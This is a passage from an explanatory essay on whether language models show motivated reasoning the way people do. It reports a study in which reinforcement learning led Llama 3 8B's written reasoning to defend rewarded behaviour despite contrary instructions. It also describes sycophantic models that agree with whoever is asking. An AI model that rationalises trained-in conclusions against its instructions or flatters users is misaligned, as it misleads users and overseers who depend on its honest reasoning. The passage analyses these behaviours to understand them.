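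### Can a model have its own motive?

Researchers can separate a model's own tendency from imitation by training copies of the model with opposite rewards and testing them without a persona. Both copies have learned from the same partisan text, so if each defends the conclusion that its rewards favored, imitation of that text can't explain the difference. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that when reinforcement learning rewarded Llama 3 8B (2024) for a kind of behavior, the model's written reasoning increasingly defended that behavior despite contrary instructions.

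Training can therefore make a model favor a conclusion and reason in support of it. This is the part of motivated reasoning that applies to AI. The tendency still differs from a wish, at least as people experience one. Reward changes the network during training, but the model receives no further reward when it answers a user. The training leaves it more likely to write some conclusions and arguments than others.

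How much this difference matters depends on whether motivated reasoning in people requires an identity to protect, which is unsettled. Many psychologists think that protecting identity is its main function, and that even a coffee drinker who doubts bad news about coffee may be defending part of who they are. Self-esteem, group membership and a personal stake in the outcome have no established counterpart in a language model. If motivated reasoning requires them, models do not share the human cause. But Hutmacher and colleagues also cite research in which people showed similar biases in simple learning tasks that had nothing to do with their identity. If past rewards are enough to bias people in such tasks, the human cause is closer to what happens in a trained model.

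There is even less support for myside bias as a cause of bad reasoning that people and AI share. People usually stay on the same side because their beliefs, friends and interests change slowly. A sycophantic model instead agrees with whoever is asking, so it may defend opposite conclusions for two users on the same day.
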